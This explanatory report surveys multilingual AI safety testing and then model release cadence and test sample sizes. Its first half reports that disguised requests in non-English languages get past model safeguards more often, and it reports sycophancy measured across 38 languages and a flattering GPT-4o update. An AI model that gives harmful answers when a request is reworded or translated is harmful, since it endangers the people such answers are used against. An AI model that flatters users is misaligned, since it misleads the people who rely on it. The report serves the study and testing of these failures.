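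Counting only refusals makes a confused model look dangerous, but counting only harmful answers makes it look safe. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, avoided both mistakes by splitting replies into three groups:

harmful answers + irrelevant or incoherent replies + real refusals = 100%

One study used 450 requests for each of ten countries, written in one main language per country and disguised to get past safeguards. The requests covered local harms, such as fraud involving South Korea's large rental deposits. Ten models from major developers gave almost no irrelevant or incoherent replies. Among 27 models built for particular countries, those that gave fewer harmful answers tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent ones, with a correlation of −0.81. Part of this correlation arises because a reply can't be in both groups. But seven of these local models had harmful-answer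 rates below 35%, and four of the seven gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than refusals. CroissantLLM, a French model, gave harmful answers only 8% of the time, but it scored close to random guessing on a general knowledge test.

A model can also interpret a request correctly but miss a local problem with it. Choi and colleagues wrote 1,000 everyday requests that each contained a cultural or legal mistake, such as choosing chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift in France, where they signify death. The ten major models detected 83.2% of the mistakes when a short question focused on them, but only 49.9% when they were details in longer tasks. The rate for longer tasks was 69.5% for the United States, 38.5% for Türkiye and 37.7% for India.

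### What the item-response study measured

Even with unclear replies set aside, a rate of harmful answers mixes several causes. The model may be unsafe in every language, or the prompts may be unusually hard to recognize as harmful. Exam designers have a similar problem when they want to know whether a low mark means a weak student or a hard question. They use item response theory, which estimates the student's ability and the question's difficulty together. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied the method to refusals, with models in place of students and harmful prompts in place of questions:

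P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

P(safe) is the probability that a model answers a prompt safely in a given language. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, with zero giving 50%. Four of the quantities matter most:

- θ is the model's general robustness, whatever the language.
- β is the difficulty of the prompt, meaning how hard it is to refuse in English.
- γ is the difficulty of the language, which is the same for every model and prompt.
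- τ is the gap specific to one prompt in one language, after the other quantities have had their effect.

The other two, α and δ, are adjustments. α describes how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and δ raises or lowers a particular model's robustness in a particular language. In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero.

For example, suppose a model has θ = 2, a prompt has β = 0, and α = 1. In English, the probability of a safe answer is σ(2), or 88%. In Swahili, if γ = 0.3, τ = 1.2 and δ = 0, it falls to σ(0.5), or 62%. Without τ it would have been 85%, so most of the drop is specific to this prompt rather than general to Swahili. A developer would therefore check the prompt's wording or subject before retraining the model on Swahili more broadly.

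The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because raising γ by half a point and lowering every τ in that language by half a point leaves all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 "anchor" prompts that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other prompts had little or no gap of their own. In simulations that resembled the real data, 3% to 27% of the anchors had such gaps, depending on how common the gaps were overall. The τ estimates are therefore useful for ranking prompts, but less reliable as exact values.

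The study ran 315 prompts in ten languages, ten times each, on 61 configurations of closed models, producing about 1.9 million responses. The configurations come from only 16 models, most of them tested at four randomness settings. Nearly all are cheaper models, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 graded the responses. Two human evaluators also graded 300 of them. On whether a response was safe, one agreed with GPT-5.2 in 93% of cases and the other in 97%.

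### What it found about low-resource languages and newer models

The usual explanation for refusal gaps is that developers do most safety training in English, so the less text a language has, the less of that training carries over. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave unsafe answers much more often in lower-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT models often fit this pattern, with the highest rates of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese.

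But 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. When only one configuration per model was counted, six of 16 models were least safe in English. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Removing replies that showed a failure to understand the language changed these rates by less than one percentage point, so such failures don't explain the differences. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, this time including some GPT models.

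The low-resource explanation still accounts for part of the results. After allowing for the overall effect of each language, Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder to refuse in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages. They more often refused a prompt on one run and answered it on the next, which a tester who runs each prompt once could easily miss.

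Some of the largest gaps came from mistakes in the test. One mistranslation turned a question about stealing a car into one about warming it up, which a model has little reason to refuse. Native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. Even so, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. In a sample of 30 accurately translated prompts with extreme gaps, native speakers found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, which makes them a poor basis for a safety test.

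Newer models were not reliably safer. Across all ten languages, the rate of unsafe answers was 3.5% for the safest Gemini configuration, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 11.8% for the least safe, which used a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. The two configurations also had different randomness settings, but these changed either model's rate by only about one point. The newer Gemini model may have answered more of the harmless-looking prompts, which would explain part of the rise. The rate also rose from 2.3% for Claude 3 Haiku to 4.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but it fell from 6.6% for GPT-4o mini to 4.2% for GPT-4.1 mini. Grok's rates ranged from 5.3% to 28.1%, but the safest configuration used reasoning and the least safe didn't, so the difference is weak evidence of whether newer versions are safer. All these figures are averages over languages, so they don't show whether the refusal gap grew.

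The method is better at explaining results for known models than at predicting results for models from new developers. When Zhang and colleagues held back a random fifth of the data, the full formula ranked a safe response above an unsafe one 94% of the time, compared with 90% for a simple lookup of each prompt's past record in each language. When they held back an entire model family, the lookup did better, with 86% compared with 83% for the formula.

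### Studies of African languages

African languages have fewer safety tests than languages from other regions, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), which narrowed about 1,500 papers to the 50 relevant to low-resource languages. Much of the recent evidence on African languages comes from small tests or small models.

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) is an exception because it tested a model behind a consumer product, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model declined about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. These gaps are large, but the test had only 14 prompts per language, so a single prompt moves a rate by seven points, which is more than the difference between Yoruba and Igbo.

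The study's design also probably exaggerates the gaps. Faruna identified refusals mainly by looking for English phrases, so a polite refusal in Hausa could count as a harmful answer. The English requests were direct, while the others had role-play or cultural framing. Both the language and the framing changed, and the framing alone might have lowered the refusal rate. Faruna defines a score for the share of English refusals that a model loses in another language:

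1 − (refusal rate in the other language ÷ refusal rate in English)

For Igala this gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. The published score is 0.55, which is just the difference between the two refusal rates, 90% and 35%.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside models instead of at their replies. They used models with downloadable weights and seven or eight billion parameters, much smaller than the leading consumer models. At each layer, a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers. The researchers subtracted the average list for harmless English prompts from the average for harmful ones. The result, r(English), is a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. They did the same in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and calculated how much of the English direction remained:

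share retained = [r(English) · r(other language)] ÷ [r(English) · r(English)]

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. A share of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in another language moved the model as far in the English refusal direction as harmful prompts in English do. For Llama, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, the share was below 10%, and sometimes negative, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Prompts rewritten for the local culture gave nearly the same results as literal translations.

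This suggests that English safety training barely carries over to these languages in small models. But Oppong and colleagues didn't count refusals, and a retained share of 5% doesn't mean a model refuses 5% of the time. It might detect harm in Hausa through a different internal signal, which a measure based on the English direction would miss.

### Sycophancy in 38 languages

Unlike refusals, which matter only when someone asks for something harmful, sycophancy can also affect ordinary conversations. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it in six models with downloadable weights and 7 to 24 billion parameters. Each model was tested on 188,100 items, on subjects from entertainment to illegal activities. Each item paired an opinion with two prewritten replies, one agreeing and one disagreeing or refusing. The researchers compared the probabilities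 the model assigned to the two replies, averaging over tokens so that a longer reply had no automatic disadvantage. The table shows how often the agreeing reply scored higher. The last column covers five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that developers' usual safety and instruction training barely includes.

| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | Five languages with almost no training coverage |
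|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Sarvam-M, built for Indian languages, did slightly better on the low-resource group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, than on the high-resource one. Training for particular languages can evidently remove the difference, but the benefit disappeared in the last group. For Qwen, the rate rose between the first and last groups by 19.8 points on dangerous subjects and 18.2 on neutral ones, so sensitive subjects got no extra protection.

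A model that understood nothing would pick the agreeing reply about half the time, and the six rates in the last column average 48%. Much of the apparent sycophancy could therefore be incomprehension, the same problem that inflated the Somali refusal gaps. That explanation is less convincing for Khmer and Lao, where several models chose the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous subjects. Shah and colleagues blame inefficient tokenization, but their study can't separate its effect from that of scarce training text. The models also chose between two fixed replies instead of writing their own, so these percentages don't predict how often users would see a sycophantic answer.

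### Where people use models and where researchers test them

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published from 2020 to 2024 at the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops. About 28% were irrelevant. Of the rest, 169 covered only English and 49 covered other languages, alone or alongside English. Researchers studied English almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. In half of the English-only papers, they did not name the language they had studied.

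The number of English-only papers grew from six in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while papers covering other languages grew from one to 35. Yong and colleagues describe this as a widening gap, which is true of the number of papers, but the English-only share was 77% in 2024, almost the same as in 2023.

Of 24 top-ranked models with published technical reports, 20 supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Yong and colleagues also show that a model's average safety score can hide poor scores in individual languages. Vicuna, an early open model, averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored 18 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 but scored lower in its worst language than PaLM 2 did in its own.

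Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. By comparison, ChatGPT's menus were available in over 50 languages by 2024, Gemma 4's training data include more than 140, and people speak more than 7,000 worldwide. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced hacking are even more concentrated in English, although people who would misuse a model for these purposes don't all work in English.

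The Frontier Model Forum adds that it is still unclear whether failures outside English come from the model or from the classifiers around it. A developer that tests only the finished app can't tell which to fix. English-only tests may also underestimate what a model can do, because some technical knowledge is easier to find in other languages. The Forum recommends full testing for the highest-priority languages, basic testing for others and a minimum safety standard for low-resource ones. Tests of deliberate attacks should cover more languages, since an attacker can choose any language the model understands.

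National AI institutes have started to share this work. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test with public bodies from the European Union and seven countries, including Kenya, Japan and the UK. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested five kinds of harm. Models were consistently weakest at resisting deliberate attempts to get around their safeguards, especially outside English. Automated judges also disagreed substantially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Most of the studies above also rely on automated judges, and a judge that is less accurate in one language can create a false safety gap or hide a real one.

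In February 2026, signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments recognized the need for better multilingual capabilities and for tests in underrepresented languages and cultures. Their statement makes the issue harder for developers to ignore, but it is weaker than a promise to test specific languages by a set date.

### Whether the gap is closing in flagship models

Rates of harmful answers have fallen a lot since 2023. Lemofouet and colleagues report that researchers that year got GPT-4 to answer up to 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages and less than 15% in high-resource ones. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, even small GPT models gave unsafe answers only 4% to 7% of the time across ten languages, including Swahili, Javanese and Bengali. The two studies used different prompts and methods, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the improvement, but methods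 alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

Choi and colleagues provide the best comparison for recent flagship models. The table shows the percentage of disguised requests that got a harmful or partly harmful answer.

| Model | United States (English) | Average of the other nine countries | Difference (points) | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4% | 3.1% | 2.7 | 9.1% (UAE) |
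| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0% | 6.1% | 2.1 | 21.1% (UAE) |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 47.9% | 7.5 | 63.8% (UAE) |
| GPT-5 mini | 37.3% | 61.7% | 24.4 | 84.7% (UAE) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 44.9% | 14.5 | 78.4% (UAE) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.1% | 52.3% | 23.2 | 80.0% (UAE) |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 33.6% | 30.5 | 48.2% (Spain) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99.3% | 98.7% | −0.6 | 100.0% (Japan) |

The rates are high partly because the researchers kept only disguised requests that had already worked on a trial model. The requests also differed from country to country, so some of the difference between languages may come from harder requests rather than from the language itself. Comparisons between models are more reliable because every model got the same set of requests.

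Claude's average difference is small, but Opus 4.6 was still five times as likely to give a harmful answer in the UAE test as in the American one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have smaller differences than the same companies' cheaper models, which people on free plans often get. Mistral's difference is close to zero because the model answered almost everything, so a small difference is a good sign only when the rates of harmful answers are also low.

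These results don't fit the low-resource explanation well either. The UAE test was in Arabic, which has hundreds of millions of speakers and far more digital text than Yoruba, yet it produced the highest rate for six of the eight models. Grok 4.20 was by far safest in English, whereas the older Grok models in the study by Zhang and colleagues were least safe in English. A developer's pattern can evidently reverse from one model or test to the next, so each new version needs testing in each language.

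None of these outside studies includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Choi and colleagues tested flagship models, but none of their ten languages is low-resource. The gap has probably narrowed in widely spoken languages for some flagship models, especially Claude. All the rates above for Hausa, Somali and Khmer come from cheaper or older models.

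## How often new models are released

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 between September 1 and October 7, 2026. The date for Fable 5.1 comes from Anthropic's *Release notes*. The dates for the other three are when they reached Google's platform, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. These count as four releases in just over five weeks, or only one if cheaper models in the same family are excluded. Whether AI companies appear to be releasing models faster depends heavily on choices like this, so a count needs fixed rules.

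### What counts as a flagship release

In the count below, a flagship release is the first day on which a new model meets three conditions:

- It has a new name or version number.
- Members of the public can use it in the developer's app, either free or at a listed price. A preview counts if access is open on those terms.
- It is the top general-purpose model in the developer's range.

Google's releases in 2026 show how much the last condition matters. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) describes a rapid series of updates to Flash, Google's line of smaller, cheaper models. Gemini 3.5 Flash came out on May 19 and 3.6 Flash 63 days later. Versions 3.7 and 3.8 followed at intervals of about three weeks. Google's releases sped up that summer only if Flash models are counted, because the company released no new top model in those months.

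It isn't always obvious which model is at the top of a company's range. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 costs less to run than Fable 5 and is better at many tasks. The count excludes Opus 5 because Anthropic sells Fable as the higher tier. OpenAI made its tiers easier to distinguish with GPT-5.6. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release* explains that the number now indicates the generation, and a name such as Sol indicates the level of capability. Sol was the flagship for only about two months before OpenAI put Astra above it.

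### Staged, suspended and cancelled releases

GPT-6 Astra reached Business and Pro subscribers a day after it went to selected organizations, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*, so its public release date is September 4, 2026. Gemini 4 Argon reached consumers 13 days after its limited release. The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* reported on September 30 that selected cybersecurity partners were getting Argon and that Google had given no public release date. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced consumer access on October 13 in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Access was included in the Google AI Pro and Ultra subscriptions, according to The News International's *How Google Gemini 4 Argon transforms enterprise AI*.

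Consumers can wait much longer for a new model. *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (Willison, 2024) gives February 15, 2024 as the release date of Gemini 1.5, but only a limited preview began that day. Subscribers to the Gemini app got Gemini 1.5 Pro 89 days later.

But leaving out every preview would be a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro was released as a public preview on February 19, 2026, and it was still a preview more than seven months later, according to the blog post *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only*. Throughout that time it was the best Pro model Google offered.

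Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch and later restored it. These were the same models, so their return doesn't count as a second release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also count as one release because they share an underlying model.

Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro to the public. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said the model would come out in June 2026. Google was still testing it in July, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026), and dropped it at the end of September. A count of releases shows only an unusually long gap before Argon, though a tally of announcements might include the model.

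### Changes under the same name

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. The new version flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Neither the update nor the withdrawal counts as a release under the first condition, although the default model's behavior changed twice within days.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list more changes of this kind. In June 2025 the company withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. In January 2026 it shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 and accidentally cut the "Extended" setting as well, which it restored 25 days later. In the 84 days between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 on five dates. Some of these changes affected only settings or instructions, but they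 could still have changed the answers users got to the same question.

Anthropic did this too in October 2024, when it launched an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name as the old one. The number of named releases is therefore a lower limit on how often a consumer model changes. Checking whether last month's test results still apply also requires the list of snapshots and settings.

### Flagship releases since 2023

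The dates in the table below come from the developers' announcements and release notes, and from Epoch AI's list of model versions. Where a model reached the app and the developer interface on different dates, the table uses the app date. For example, o1 reached ChatGPT on December 5, 2024, but Epoch AI lists it under December 17, when developers got it. OpenAI offered GPT models and o-series reasoning models side by side as flagships for about a year, and the table includes both. It also includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet because Anthropic released no new Opus between March 2024 and May 2025.

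| Developer | Model | Public release | Days since the previous flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | November 6, 2023 | 237 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 189 |
| OpenAI | o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 122 |
| OpenAI | o1 | December 5, 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 16, 2025 | 48 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 113 |
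| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | 97 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 29 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 84 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 49 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | 77 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 4, 2026 | 57 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | 74 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | July 11, 2023 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 2.1 | November 21, 2023 | 133 |
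| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | March 4, 2024 | 104 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | 108 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 249 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | 87 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 111 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 73 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 70 |
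| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 42 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | 84 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | By November 17, 2026 | 77 at most |
| Google | PaLM 2 (in Bard) | May 10, 2023 | – |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | December 6, 2023 | 210 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | February 8, 2024 | 64 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 14, 2024 | 96 |
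| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro | February 5, 2025 | 267 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | 48 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 238 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | 93 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | 236 |

Google also released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. In the table, it counts as another model of the same generation rather than a successor to Argon.

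The next table gives the median interval for each developer. Each interval belongs to the year in which it ended.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 237 days | 122 days | 84 days | 74 days |
| Anthropic | 133 days | 106 days | 99 days | 70 days |
| Google | 210 days | 80 days | 238 days | 165 days |

OpenAI and Anthropic now release flagship models much more often than in 2023, but most of OpenAI's speedup came before 2026. Google shows no clear trend. Counting Neon would cut Google's median gap between releases in 2026 to 93 days, which is still longer than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

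These medians are based on only one to five intervals per developer per year. Anthropic's 70-day median excludes Fable 5.2. Including it would give a median between 56 and 72 days, depending on the exact release date. The 12 days between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are also a poor measure of development speed, because Fable belongs to a new tier above Opus. Selected organizations had been using a model of that class, Claude Mythos Preview, since April.

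Anthropic's median interval between releases still falls from 2025 to 2026 under a looser definition of which models count. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-priced model from September 2025, scored higher than Opus 4.1 on Epoch AI's index of model capability. Including it lowers the 2025 median from 99 days to 75. If Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also count, the 2026 median drops below 50 days, more than a third lower than in 2025.

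### Why pooled counts exaggerate the speedup

Many published figures combine several developers and measure the time from one release to the next, whoever made it. If n developers release models at average intervals of T₁, T₂ and so on, the pooled average is

pooled interval = 1 ÷ (1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + … + 1/Tₙ)

If five developers each release a model every 60 days, the pooled interval between releases is 12 days. If five more developers join them at the same pace, it falls to six days, even though no developer has sped up.

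The flagship table shows the same effect on a smaller scale. In the 341 days after GPT-5.2, the three companies released 13 flagships, or one every 26 days on average, but the median gap between a company's own flagships was 74 days for OpenAI and 165 for Google. Willison described a more extreme case in March 2024, when four different companies had released models at or near GPT-4's level within four weeks. One of them was Anthropic, whose previous flagship was 104 days older than its new one.

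Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report, gives a widely shared count of releases by ten developers, taken from an online tracker. The tracker lists 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025, so the average time between releases across all ten fell from 17.4 days to 4.3. Part of the increase came from Mistral and DeepSeek, which released their first models only in the last months of 2023 and account for 53 of the tracker's 223 releases. In 2025, each developer released a model every 43 days on average.

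The tracker lists 63 OpenAI releases up to July 2026, compared with 13 in the table above. Some of the others predate GPT-4, but most must be smaller models and variants, so the 43 days are not the time between flagships. Growth in the tracker's count slowed from 162% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. If releases continue at their January to July pace, it would be about 12% in 2026.

Keenable also looked at models that took the outright lead on a benchmark index. The average gap over the last five such models fell from 147.2 days at the end of 2024 to 15.8 a year later, then rose to 28.2 by July 2026. This measure leaves out minor variants but still combines models from every developer.

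The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that top models now last about seven weeks, another figure that is easy to misread as a release interval. Epoch AI, which did the original analysis, measured how long each model held first place on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and the 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, held first place for a median of about seven weeks.

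A developer can release a major model without taking first place. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 161.0, slightly below the 161.3 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The lead can also pass between two versions from one company. GPT-5's 61 days at the top ended when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored less than half a point higher. Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, and acknowledges that several leads would last longer if it required a statistically significant difference. The seven-week figure is a reasonable measure of how close the competition is, but it doesn't show how long any company takes to replace its own flagship.

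### Whether AI-assisted development explains the shorter intervals

In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, suggested that if AI can help improve itself even slightly, the companies that benefit should release models and products faster. He thought this was already happening, but only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested the idea by counting major releases from five developers since early 2023.

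SwiftAlerts counted each developer's releases over the previous four quarters. By the second quarter of 2026, the totals were six for Anthropic, five for OpenAI, four for Google, two for DeepSeek and none for Meta. Over the whole period, Anthropic's rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled. DeepSeek's was steady, Meta's had fallen, and Google's had stayed flat until a jump in the spring of 2026.

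The flagship table matches SwiftAlerts' totals for Anthropic and OpenAI in that period but lists only two releases for Google. SwiftAlerts included Gemini 3.5, which existed only as Flash in June 2026, so at least part of Google's jump came from a cheaper model. SwiftAlerts also said it excluded point releases, yet it counted GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. These problems affect Google's result more than the finding about Anthropic and OpenAI.

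SwiftAlerts attributes the speedup to the companies' engineers using each model to help build the next one. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code to build tools for training and testing the next Claude, and OpenAI's staff use Codex to improve Codex. The weights of each model never change after release, and SwiftAlerts describes its explanation as a much weaker claim than saying that AI improves itself. It also acknowledges that more money, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same speedup.

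If the loop were compounding strongly, the intervals between releases should have kept shrinking after June. OpenAI and Anthropic each released six flagships in the 12 months to early December 2026, compared with SwiftAlerts' totals of five for OpenAI and six for Anthropic. Five months is too short to rule anything out, and the companies may have used the extra speed to develop their cheaper models.

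Google's releases offer mixed evidence that AI speeds up model development. Shao reported that Google credited long-running AI agents that "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models" with speeding up work on Gemini 3.8 Flash. That model came out three weeks after its predecessor. But eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* reports that Google also said AI generated 75% of its code, and the company's flagship model was still months late.

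Writing code evidently did not cause the flagship's delay. Android Authority relayed a Bloomberg report that Google had updated the model's training data to improve its coding, with disappointing results. Many teams were building overlapping tools, preparing each release involved several layers of people, and employees competed for computing power. Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded candidates for 3.5 Pro because they didn't improve enough on Flash. Flash also takes less computing power to modify, so several teams can try different changes at once. AI assistance may therefore shorten the intervals between releases of small models well before it does so for the largest ones.

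Competition is a simpler explanation for some short intervals. Gemini 3 Pro came out on November 18, 2025. As 9to5Mac recounts, OpenAI declared a "code red" and released GPT-5.2 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. That was 29 days after GPT-5.1, the shortest interval between OpenAI flagships in the table. Three weeks is very little time to develop a flagship from scratch, so OpenAI probably brought forward a model it already had. Competition can shorten the interval between releases without speeding up research.

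A company can also decide to release models more often. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* describes a move by Google to monthly releases, which the consultancy interprets as an attempt to match competitors. Monthly releases could divide the same progress into smaller steps.

Judging roughly by scores on Epoch AI's index, the steps between flagship models have become smaller since late 2024, when OpenAI went from 129.3 with the November version of GPT-4o to 142.7 with o1. No later step between flagships in the table came close to that 13-point gain through June 2026, and GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5. But the steps have not clearly shrunk since 2025. Anthropic's four steps from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 averaged 2.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the three steps from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. OpenAI averaged 2.8 points per step from o1 to GPT-5.2, leaving out GPT-4.5,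 and 2.4 from there to GPT-5.5. The uncertainty around a single score is larger than most of these steps, so only the averages are worth comparing.

Smaller steps can therefore explain part of the speedup since 2024, but they don't explain Anthropic's shorter intervals in 2026 well, because its steps stayed about the same size. AI-assisted development should shorten intervals without making the steps smaller, but so should more staff and computing power, and release dates alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

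## What these trends demand of testing before and after release

A typical safety test consists of short English prompts that a team runs on one snapshot. How much a clean result proves depends on three claims:

- A model's behavior varies with the length and language of the input.
- Each new version can change that behavior.
- Testers have limited time with each version.

If all three are true, the result supports only the conclusion that, with those settings, that snapshot rarely failed on short English prompts like the ones in the test. A claim that the model is safe for Hausa speakers in long chats needs more evidence, or a reason to think the result applies to them too.

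Most of the evidence that behavior varies with prompt length and language comes from older or smaller models, and the variation may have almost disappeared in the best ones. GPT-6 Astra retrieves passages almost perfectly near a million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6's rate of harmful answers was only about two percentage points higher outside the United States than in it. If flagship models behave the same at all lengths and in all languages, short English prompts are a cheap and representative sample, which would justify running fewer tests with long or non-English prompts. Some of those tests would still be needed, because the outside studies of refusals in Hausa and Somali didn't cover these flagships, and people on free plans often get smaller models.

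Most updates are small, so test results from earlier versions probably still apply to most behaviors. But the size of an update, as measured by general ability, is a poor guide to which behaviors it changes. Claude Opus 4.7 was better at programming than Opus 4.6 but much worse at eight-needle retrieval, and OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic but didn't come with a new name.

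Developers are partly responsible for any shortage of testing time, because they can pay for more computers to run thousands of tests at once, or delay the release. But more computers don't help much with designing a new test, finding Yoruba speakers to check the answers or fixing the problems it uncovers.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p each time it gets a certain kind of request. The chance of seeing no harmful answers in n independent trials is

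(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials is about 5%. A tester who sees none in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is 3/n, so 100 such trials still allow a failure rate of 3%.

A rate of 1 harmful answer per 1,000 risky requests may still be too high for an app with a billion weekly users. If one user in 10,000 made one such request each week, the model would give 100 harmful answers a week.

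If a model shows no failures in 3,000 trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but only for the language, input length and kind of request tested. Repeating the test for every combination of ten languages, ten kinds of request and four input lengths would take 400 tests and 1.2 million trials. Even then, if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 for every combination, about 20 of the 400 would show no failures by luck. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 for all 400 combinations at once, testers would need about 9,000 trials per combination, or 3.6 million in total.

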